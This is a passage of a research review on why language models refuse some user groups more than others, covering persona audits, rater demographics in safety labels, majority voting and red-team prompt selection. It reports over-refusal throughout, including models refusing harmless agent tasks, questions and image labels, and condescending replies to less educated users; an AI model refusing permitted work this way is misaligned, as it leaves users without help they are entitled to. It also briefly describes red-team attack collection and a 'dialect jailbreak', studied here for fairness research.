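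Race also has no consistent effect across models. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often (43%), while Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most often (11.9% and 22.0%). In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), a test built on a survey about abortion stigma, Llama 3.1 8B refused at least one of three attempts for 75.0% of personas whose race was given as "Other", compared with 8.1% of white personas. No other model in that test ever refused.

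The gaps for transgender and non-binary users are larger, at least on one task. In *Refusal as silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V to label the person in a picture as female or male. It refused significantly more often when the user persona was transgender or non-binary. An earlier version, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), gives the refusal rates for 630 images. They averaged 42% for transgender personas, ranging from 32% to 56% across races, and 31% for non-binary personas, ranging from 18% to 40%. Rates were much lower for personas described only as men or women.

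When Luo and colleagues asked about the emotion in the same pictures, refusal rates did not differ between personas, so GPT-4V did not refuse transgender users more often on every task. The wording of the gender task may be part of the reason. It had the user say "my response is", followed by the two options, so the model had to pick a binary label on behalf of someone who had just described themselves as non-binary or transgender. A model trained to avoid assumptions about gender might refuse that request more readily, though the refusal still leaves the user without a label for the picture.

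Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested false refusals with multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when a biography described the user as a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B refused this user slightly less often than a user with no biography.

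Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the replies in which models had refused, and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, but in less than 1% of those to highly educated ones. In one reply, Claude said that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also refused questions on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and Judaism. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes a matched case in which Claude refused to answer a question about nuclear bombs for a less educated Russian, but answered it correctly for a highly educated user. Both users had biographies, so the presence of a biography can't explain the difference.

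Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have taught Claude to withhold answers from people it might mislead. They did not test this, and a study of finished models could not show whether it is true.

### The effect of any self-description

Models sometimes refuse more often when given a biography of the user, almost regardless of what it contains. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused harmless agent tasks, in which a model takes actions rather than only answering. The models were given either no information about the user, a short biography, or the same biography with a mental health disclosure added.

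| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and mental health disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% refused | 38.1% refused | 46.0% refused |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% refused | 27.8% refused | 32.4% refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% refused | 13.1% refused | 15.9% refused |

For Opus and Haiku, more than half of the total rise came from the biography alone, so comparing the last column with the first overstates the effect of the mental health disclosure. It is fairer to compare a biography that includes the disclosure with one that doesn't, which gives a rise of 8 points for Opus, 5 for Haiku and 3 for Sonnet.

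Other results suggest that neutral details about the user have little effect on refusals in ordinary conversation. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), six models replied to 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts. Adding that the writer was a student or a teacher changed no model's refusal rate by more than 3.4 percentage points. The study counted a reply that only referred the writer elsewhere as a refusal. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) likewise reports that disclosing an LGBTQIA+ or a straight identity did not lead to avoidance in any of its conditions. That test covered only 450 responses to 50 questions, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

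The distinction between including a biography and what it says also changes how to read the main test of dialect. In the better comparison, where neither set of prompts includes a biography, AAL has no advantage over standard English. On roughly 2,200 prompts each, Gemma 3 12B gave 116 evasive replies to the AAL wording and 95 to the standard one. Haq and Saldías describe the model's low refusal rate on AAL prompts as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past its safeguards, but they compared AAL prompts without a biography to prompts with a biography that stated the user's race.

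Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, did lower the number, to 16. But each dialect appeared in only one fixed instruction, so the wording of that instruction could explain even this drop. The second model that Haq and Saldías tested, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused.

Direct tests so far give no clear answer on whether AAL raises refusals. Gemma refused AAL and standard English prompts at nearly the same rate, while Llama 3.1 8B refused AAL prompts nearly twice as often in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. Both are small open models. Haq and Saldías also cite evidence that reward models give AAL text lower scores, but that evidence doesn't measure refusals.

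### Invented personas and real conversations

Personas written by a language model are likely to be caricatures. Li and colleagues discarded sets with obvious problems, including one in which white personas took pride in their "White American heritage". In the remaining sets, only the female personas mentioned their gender, and Asian-American personas always named the country their family came from, while Black and white ones might not. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may exaggerate the results. Real users with little formal education would rarely mention it, and would be even less likely to describe themselves in stereotypes.

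Li and colleagues see some value in using personas written by GPT-3.5, because they reveal what the model associates with a group. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find out whether a model can discriminate, but such personas don't help estimate how often real users encounter the problem.

The choice of requests also inflates the gaps. Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one of 22 trial personas but not for all of them. This helps detect an effect, since a request that the model always answers can't show one. But if only 20 of every 100 political requests were borderline in this way, and the model treated the other 80 the same for everyone, a gap of 32 points on the borderline requests would be a gap of 6.4 points overall.

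In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The names were typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats.

GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random prompts on nine criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between genders and by at most 0.15% between races, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Eloundou and colleagues say they also assessed refusal rates, but refusal is not one of the nine criteria. The ratings are therefore indirect evidence about refusals, but they make a large gap on everyday requests unlikely, because frequent refusals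 to one group should have lowered that group's completeness ratings.

Two groups could have similar refusal rates overall but very different ones on sensitive requests. If 1 prompt in 100 were borderline and the groups' refusal rates differed by 30 percentage points on those prompts alone, the gap across all prompts would be only 0.3 points. A gap that small could easily go unnoticed in average quality ratings. The findings of the OpenAI study and the persona studies may therefore both be correct for the requests they used.

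Names are also a weaker signal than biographies. In one version of OpenAI's test, the name came with a system message saying that the user's profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should not mention it unless the request is directly related. In the other studies, the persona's self-description usually comes immediately before the request, with no such instruction. Even within OpenAI's study, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had filled in.

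Names can still produce large gaps in some models. Kashif and colleagues cite work by Chehbouni and colleagues in which Llama 2 refused harmless prompts far more often with names associated with Muslims than with names associated with white people. Llama 2 is older than the models in OpenAI's study, and because it already refused harmless prompts, its refusal rates could differ more between names.

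Name-swapping tests also keep the wording and subject of each message the same, but people from different groups write differently and ask about different things, as Eloundou and colleagues point out. If a model refuses one group more often because of these differences, these tests will not detect the gap.

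## How the backgrounds of raters affect safety labels and trained models

Unequal refusals may start with the people who rate a model's training data, because raters' backgrounds could affect the labels they give. The way a developer combines those labels determines how much of that effect reaches the model. The studies below measured people's ratings, or the toxicity and emotional awareness of models trained on those ratings, but none counted a trained model's refusals.

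### Who rates the data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. In a group that small, the views of a few raters can shift many labels. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) describes some datasets as geographically homogeneous, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, another early collection of human preferences.

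Researchers often can't check who the raters were. Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets that report both where raters come from and demographic details such as age and gender. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified. In one of those, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone. The search covered research datasets, not the private data behind commercial chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence of what developers record or disclose.

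### Disagreement about what is safe

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five. In the conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and raters judged its last reply. In one of the two sets, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104, including 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino and 25 white raters. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an unsafe rating. About 33% of the ratings were unsafe and just over 60% were safe.

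In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. A developer who replaced the experts with this diverse crowd's majority vote would get far fewer unsafe labels.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses both DICES sets together, which contain 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. It opens with a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical difference is smaller.

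To estimate typical differences, they used multilevel models, which give every rater and every conversation a separate baseline:

rating = overall average + strictness of this rater + severity of this conversation + effects of the rater's groups

This keeps a few very strict raters, or a few shocking conversations, from being mistaken for a group effect. With other factors held constant, ratings did not clearly differ by race alone. Men and women probably did rate differently (89% probability), but the difference was unlikely to be large (38%).

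Some combinations of demographic traits mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to do so. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity, though there were only ten of them. Their estimated chance of giving an unsafe rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a difference of 11 points for white raters. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval, from 0.79 to 15.71, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

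Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Older raters give fewer safe ratings in the results, while the discussion describes younger raters as stricter.

Including the raters' groups improved the model's fit only slightly. With only the rater and conversation baselines, the model accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and it stayed at 60.4% when Homan and colleagues let the effects of race vary with gender, age and education. The small improvement is partly unavoidable, because a separate baseline for each rater already accounts for most of what that rater's groups could explain.

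### How a majority vote removes a minority's judgment

Most developers need one label per answer. In this invented example, ten raters judge three answers, and eight of the raters belong to group A.

| Answer | Unsafe votes, group A (of 8) | Unsafe votes, group B (of 2) | Majority label | Share of unsafe votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at group A | 7 | 1 | Unsafe | 80% |
| Insult aimed at group B | 2 | 2 | Safe | 40% |
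| Harmless answer | 0 | 0 | Safe | 0% |

The insult aimed at group B gets the same label as the harmless answer, even though both raters from group B objected to it. A larger pool would not help, because 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B who voted in the same proportions would produce the same labels. A model trained on these labels could learn to refuse requests for insults about group A and comply with requests for insults about group B. Recording the share of unsafe votes instead of a single label would at least preserve the difference between the insult and the harmless answer.

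Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters' countries into four quadrants using two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. They then searched real ratings for culturally sensitive items, which they define as those that the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. For example, all five raters from one traditional quadrant marked an angry comment about the Catholic Church as harmful, while none of the eight from a secular quadrant did. Without raters from the first quadrant, the comment would have been labeled safe.

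Culturally sensitive items made up roughly 10% of most of the datasets that could be analysed, and 13.1% of the larger DICES set. Some of these items may have been flagged by chance, because the method accepts as few as three ratings per quadrant. If two of three votes in one quadrant are unsafe and none of three in another are, the formula gives a probability of 0.64, and any item above 0.5 counts as culturally sensitive. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share falls to about 3%.

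### Models trained on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines both how raters' backgrounds affect their labels and how those labels affect trained models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the online platform Prolific. Each person rated five prompt-answer pairs from a pool of 1,761 on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training. To show raters a wide range of views, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

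Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated it 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are not differences in points on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings for the two groups in a comparison. They used DPO (the method that trains directly on preferred and rejected answers) and repeated the training on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

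Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised the models' emotional awareness by 4.9 percentage points, and training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6 points. Training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. (The paper's introduction gives 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4.) All three differences were statistically significant, but each appeared only in the quality being rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

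Models trained on ratings from the groups that rated emotional awareness higher scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous raters mark down fewer cold answers, which leaves the model less to learn from. Another is that GPT-4o mini, the judge, may score emotional awareness by a standard closer to that of white or liberal raters. Models trained on those raters' ratings would then score higher even if every model had learned its own raters' standard equally well. Having people from each group evaluate the models could separate these explanations.

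Pooling seven models also makes the results look more certain than they are. All seven were trained on ratings from the same people, so if the Black participants in this sample were unusual, every model would be affected. The 138 Black participants provided at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness for training.

Other decisions about the ratings made a bigger difference to toxicity than the raters' gender did.

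| Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 3.5 points |
| Five-point scale or two-point | 4.4 points |
| All ratings or majority vote | 8.4 points |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 20.3 points |

In each row, the first option produced the less toxic model. Ali and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that disagreement is informative and that majority voting weakens safety by suppressing minority views.

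The study's figures suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. Training on all the ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, and training on the average rating for each answer lowered it by 22.9 points, even though an average hides who disagreed. Using a single rater's judgment, which also gives one label per answer, lowered it by only 14.6 points. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from using every rating to reduce noise. Unanimous ratings probably did worst because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left few to train on. The result is still a good reason to avoid majority votes, but it doesn't show that the minority's views in particular made the models safer.

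The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour. It does not show whether refusals change too, because a less toxic model may refuse more often or comply more politely.

### How much a rater's background explains

Raters from the same group often disagree about what is toxic. Ali and colleagues report their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was low in every group, at 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants, 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants.

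Low agreement within groups does not make groups irrelevant, however, because agreement between groups may be lower still. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore divide one by the other:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means the group makes no difference. If alpha were 0.38 within a group and 0.30 between its members and other raters, the value would be about 1.27. To test whether such a value could arise by chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a value at least as extreme. In DICES and a second dataset, on offensive posts, they found that some groups disagreed systematically with others.

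The main evidence that raters' demographics matter little comes from attempts to predict individual ratings. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would rate the toxicity of online comments. Adding a component for the rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions. Assigning raters to random groups worked just as well. For women, the F1 score was 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. But these models had already learned from each rater's other ratings, so the test measured only what demographics add to that individual information.

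In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating on five datasets, including a DICES set of 350 conversations. They tested it on raters it had seen in training and on new ones. For raters it had seen, age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and an identification number for the rater improved them much more. For new raters, demographics added almost nothing to the text alone. The benefit of demographics for raters seen in training came mostly from people with a rare combination of traits, which the model could use to recognise them.

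*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) bears most directly on refusals, because its raters judged requests rather than answers. A hundred people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them borderline. The content of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings, while ten demographic and psychological traits of the raters explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the traits could interact. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race had no significant effect by itself, but it slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

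Raters' attitudes to a particular text may affect their labels more than their demographics do. *Who and What?* (2026) divided a dataset in three different ways and found only two rater characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings every time: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post, and whether the rater wanted it removed. Both are so similar to a toxicity rating that this result is unsurprising. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), gender had no significant effect on labels once the analysis accounted for differences between tweets and languages. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tried to predict which raters would give inconsistent answers and found that demographics did not identify them.

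Saakyan and colleagues, who favour more diverse rater pools, report similarly small numbers. Across their eight datasets, demographics accounted for an average of 5.25% of the variation between raters, and cultural zones for 5.08%. In six of the eight, adding cultural zones to demographics improved predictions.

A factor that explains little of the variation in ratings can still have a large effect on a model. In the invented RLHF example given earlier, an 11-point difference in how often raters preferred a refusal became a 25-point difference in refusal rates. If those 11 points separated two pools of raters, the pool a rater belonged to would explain only 1.4% of the variation in individual votes. But averaging thousands of votes largely removes individual quirks while leaving the difference between the pools. Both sides of this debate can therefore be right, since one is about predicting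 a person's rating and the other is about the average that a model learns.

A refusal gap between target groups requires raters to be stricter about some groups than others, for example because people react more strongly to attacks on their own group. A pool of raters that is stricter about every group to the same degree will instead produce a model that refuses more of everything. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite a finding by Goyal and colleagues that LGBTQ raters tend to judge homophobic content as more toxic than other raters do. General measures of how much demographics explain ratings can miss such an effect, because most texts in a broad dataset don't attack the rater's group. Raters' racial bias in judging the toxicity of AAL text is a related problem that mainly affects classifiers trained on those labels.

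### What an experiment on refusals would need

No study described here has trained models on different groups' ratings and then counted refusals by target group. To do so, researchers could show raters matched prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and ask which answer is better. They would then train one model on each rater group's choices and measure its refusal gap on new matched prompts. They should also train models on the choices of randomly selected sets of raters, whose refusal gaps will differ somewhat by chance. Only a larger difference between the rater groups' models would point to the raters' backgrounds.

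To compare raters' reactions to refusals across versions of a prompt that mention different groups, researchers would have to keep the wording of the refusals constant. If the refusals in one version were blunter, raters might reject them for their bluntness and not because of the group. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people judged how ethically appropriate different chatbot responses were. The type of response, such as a direct refusal or partial compliance, accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Direct refusals got the most negative reactions.

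The experiment would also have to be large. With two rater groups and two target groups, it would need about 12,500 independent votes, or about 3,100 for each of the four combinations, if raters prefer refusal about half the time. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the rater groups in how much more often they prefer refusal for one target group than for the other. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 ratings for each quality they measured.

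### AI raters

A developer can avoid disagreement among human raters by using a language model instead, as OLMo 2's developers did when they used GPT-4o to score candidate answers. The model's judgments then replace those of a whole pool of people, and any difference in how it treats groups will recur in every rating. Adding more ratings from the same model does not average out this error.

Asking a model to judge as a member of a particular group has not reliably restored the missing perspectives. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict if the majority in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. They trained two models for the task and only gave instructions to the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the one dataset in this test with ratings from all four quadrants, no model consistently did better than labelling everything unsafe. Orlikowski and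 colleagues also found in *Beyond Demographics* that giving a rater's demographics to a Llama 3 model that had not been trained for the task had no consistent benefit.

Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* They gave three models prompts together with a demographic profile and asked for a safety score. GPT-4o's scores were consistent (a reliability of 0.87 out of 1) and changed little with the profile, which they interpret as robustness. But no people rated these prompts, so the results don't show whether the scores should have changed. A model that ignored the profile would look robust by this measure, even on the lynching conversation that divided Black and white raters.

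Their dataset may also be less varied than it appears. Its 43,050 prompts are based on DICES, which has only 1,340 conversations. The number of prompts equals the 350 conversations multiplied by 123 raters, so many prompts may repeat a conversation with a different rater's profile attached.

Models may be more useful for deciding which items people should rate. Saakyan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to tell culturally sensitive items from items that every quadrant considered safe. It reached an F1 score of 0.72, a modest gain over the 0.67 that would come from calling every item sensitive. Training it still required ratings from people in all four quadrants.

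## How the choice of red-team prompts ties group names to refusal

The choice of harmful prompts, made before anyone rates the answers, determines which group names appear alongside refusals in a model's training data. If most of the training prompts that mention Muslims are hateful, the model could learn to link the word "Muslim" with refusing. The best evidence for this mechanism comes from an experiment on wording other than group names, and the closest test with group names used small, old models.

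### How harmless wording becomes a refusal trigger

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned models on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with answers. Training minimised this loss:

L = α × (loss on harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts)

The loss on each example falls as the model becomes more likely to give the response in the training data. When α is 1, training uses only the refusals. When α is 0.2, the loss on harmless prompts counts four times as much as the loss on harmful ones.

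This formula doesn't identify which words make a prompt harmful. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The model can lower its loss by linking refusal to "fake", but also to "create a video" or even "can you help me". Only harmless examples that contain the same phrases can correct the last two links.

To find such triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o make each harmful prompt harmless with as few changes as possible. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it, which left 248 triggers. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger three times, moving further from the original each time. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, in a version that rarely refuses anything, refused these harmless prompts before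 and after SFT.

| Harmless prompt | Before SFT | After SFT, α = 1 | After SFT, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The results for α = 1 reveal little about wording, because a model trained only on refusals will refuse almost anything. With α at 0.2, the refusal rate fell from 71% to 45% as the prompts lost details from the original. Rewording the prompts without changing their content made almost no difference, so the model seems to have linked refusal to that content more than to exact phrases. If this also holds for groups, a model could link refusal to descriptions of a group as well as to its name.

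Llama 2 showed a similar decline, from 67% to 32%, after fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse even when it has begun to comply.

But similarity to the triggers can't be the whole explanation. Even the loosest rewordings had a refusal rate of 45%, up from 2% before training. When Xue and colleagues used Alpaca, a general set of instructions, as the harmless data, the Llama 3 model went from refusing no grade-school maths problems to refusing 96%, even though these have little in common with requests for help with theft. Training apparently made the model more likely to refuse in general, as well as more sensitive to particular content.

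Xue and colleagues also examined Llama 2's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt at each layer of the model. They compared the hidden states of ordinary harmless prompts with those of the triggers, using cosine similarity averaged over the layers from the fifteenth onward. The prompts that Llama 2 refused were closer to their most similar triggers than the prompts it answered were to theirs. This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The later layers may already represent the coming refusal, in which case refused prompts would resemble triggers because the model is about to refuse both.

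### From harmless wording to group names

Xue and colleagues did not test group names, but their rewriting would tend to leave them in place, since a hateful request about a group can usually be made harmless without changing the group.

The loss formula shows what could happen to a name. Suppose it appears in h harmful prompts and b harmless ones, and the model has nothing else to go on. The loss is lowest when the model refuses with probability

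p = αh / (αh + (1 − α)b)

This table applies the formula to three invented groups.

| Group | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | p, α = 0.5 | p, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90% | 69% |
| B | 20 | 180 | 10% | 3% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Group A's name becomes a refusal trigger. The model might refuse a harmless question about the group's holidays, but the name could also tip it toward refusing a disguised attack that it would otherwise miss. Group C appears in only two examples, which would barely change the model, so the model has to judge by the rest of the prompt. The group's name causes no false refusals and gives no extra protection. Group B's name also gives little protection, even though the data contain 20 attacks on the group, because the name appears nine times as often in harmless prompts. A name's effect depends more on the proportion of its appearances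 that end in refusal than on the number of attacks.

A real model processes the name together with the rest of the prompt and may apply what it learned about one group to similar groups. The formula therefore exaggerates the effect of a name. It also implies that false refusals and protection should correlate, but the audits only partly support this.

### A test with group names

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) searched for 50 identity terms in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) preference dataset, which others have used to train more than 200 models. About 73% of the dataset consists of ordinary requests for help, and the rest is red-team conversations. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the red-team part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpful part.

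They then trained three models, GPT-2 Large, OPT 2.7B and Pythia 2.8B, first with SFT and then with DPO. They chose old models that had not had extensive safety training, so that any refusals the models learned would come from HH. To compare groups, they filled 25 harmless templates with each identity term and collected 25 responses to every prompt. GPT-2 refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Because every term was used in the same templates, the surrounding wording can't explain the gap.

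Chehbouni and colleagues also trained each model on a version of HH that excluded every prompt containing an identity term. This removed 6,724 of the 160,800 training examples, about 4%. The next table shows refusal rates on XSTest, a general test of harmless and harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts, full data | Harmless prompts, filtered data | Harmful prompts, full data | Harmful prompts, filtered data |
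|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| OPT | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Pythia | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |

False refusals fell in two of the three models, and missed refusals rose in all three. This is roughly what we would expect if the removed prompts had taught the models to react to names, since a name that triggers refusal does so in both harmful and harmless prompts.

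The experiment is only moderate evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained after removing 4% of the data at random, so some of the change could come from having less red-team data. Refusals of harmless prompts fell for almost all identity terms, not only for those over-represented in red-team conversations, which also suggests a general effect. They write that refusal rates broadly follow the skew in the data, but they give no correlation.

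Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and in many of these refusals the models wrote that they did not understand the question. This probably comes from HH. In a sample of about 4,200 red-team conversations, only 11.8% of the preferred answers declined the request or explained why it was harmful. Another 44.5% were useless, for example because the model misunderstood the request, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A reply of "I don't understand" still leaves the user without an answer, but a model trained on a newer dataset with clear refusals might learn something different about the same names.

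### Who wrote the prompts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its red-team data. The 324 crowdworkers, all in the United States, carried out 38,961 attacks, but about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, or some 620 each. The workers chose their own targets. Some reused a single request for insults and changed little except the target, because they earned more by finishing quickly. One person's choices could therefore noticeably change how often a group's name appears in the data.

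Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. Only a few reported a disability. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether a worker's background affected which groups they attacked.

Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics, but the labels do not record which groups the workers attacked. Brito and colleagues point out that BeaverTails and WildGuard, two large safety datasets, also classify prompts by type of harm and not by target. A developer could balance hate speech against fraud and violence in such a dataset without noticing that most of the hate speech concerned a few groups.

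BeaverTails contains more than 300,000 question-answer pairs. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, its developers built it from Anthropic's red-team data, so it may have inherited whatever skew the Anthropic crowdworkers produced. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) gives a BeaverTails example in which the prompt asks for insults for Arabs and the response is a refusal. One example can't show how common such prompts are, or whether harmless prompts about Arabs balance them. Researchers can check by searching the text for group names, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with HH, although a search will miss attacks that describe a group without naming it.

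Developers can also decide in advance which groups the prompts will cover. *STAR* (2024) randomly assigned each red-teamer working on hate speech or stereotypes a group to target, defined by gender, race or both. People from the targeted group then judged the result. This evens out coverage of gender and race, but the assignment did not include disability, age, religion or sexual orientation.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes red-team datasets as mostly in English and overwhelmingly the work of institutions in the Global North.

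### Which groups hate-speech datasets cover

Hate-speech datasets are mainly used to train classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. Some also provide source material for safety prompts, as ToxiGen did for MiJaBench. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 hate-speech datasets published up to March 2022. Researchers based in the United States helped create 27% of the datasets, and 61% were in English.

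Yu and colleagues recorded which targets dataset creators named in their definitions or procedures. They also searched the hateful texts in 15 widely used English datasets for keywords. The table's last column repeats the MiJaBench results for how well models protected the matching groups in English prompts.

| Target | Datasets that name it | Hateful texts with a keyword | Protection in MiJaBench |
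|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 38% | 9% | Black people above average |
| Gender | 35% | 22% | Women below average |
| Religion | 32% | 4% | Muslims and Jewish people above average |
| Sexuality | 22% | 8% | LGBTQIA+ people above average |
| Disability | Rare | 9% | Disabled people below average |

The keyword counts are rough, since the keywords identified the right target in only 21 of the 33 texts checked. Disability may score as high as race because the keywords came largely from a catalogue of hateful terms, and people use some slurs about disability as general insults. A model that sees many such slurs won't necessarily learn to react to the phrase "people with physical disabilities".

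Yu and colleagues found that the most common target was race in English and Portuguese datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic and Turkish ones. Of the five Indian datasets listed in *HateDay* (2024), four cover religion and three cover caste.

### Does US-centred data explain the ranking?

Brito and colleagues attribute their ranking to training data dominated by American public debate, from which models memorise which groups to protect. They inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not count group names in any training data.

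The strong protection of Black people fits their explanation, as does the large share of datasets that come from the United States and name race as a target. The results for women and Native Americans fit it badly. Gender is the second most common target in the datasets and has the most keyword matches, and Native Americans are an American group, yet models protected both less than average. The formula for p could explain the result for women, because their name appears in a great many harmless prompts, but that would be true of data from any country.

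Yu and colleagues found that disability was a rare target across languages, so datasets from outside the United States might also leave disabled people weakly protected.

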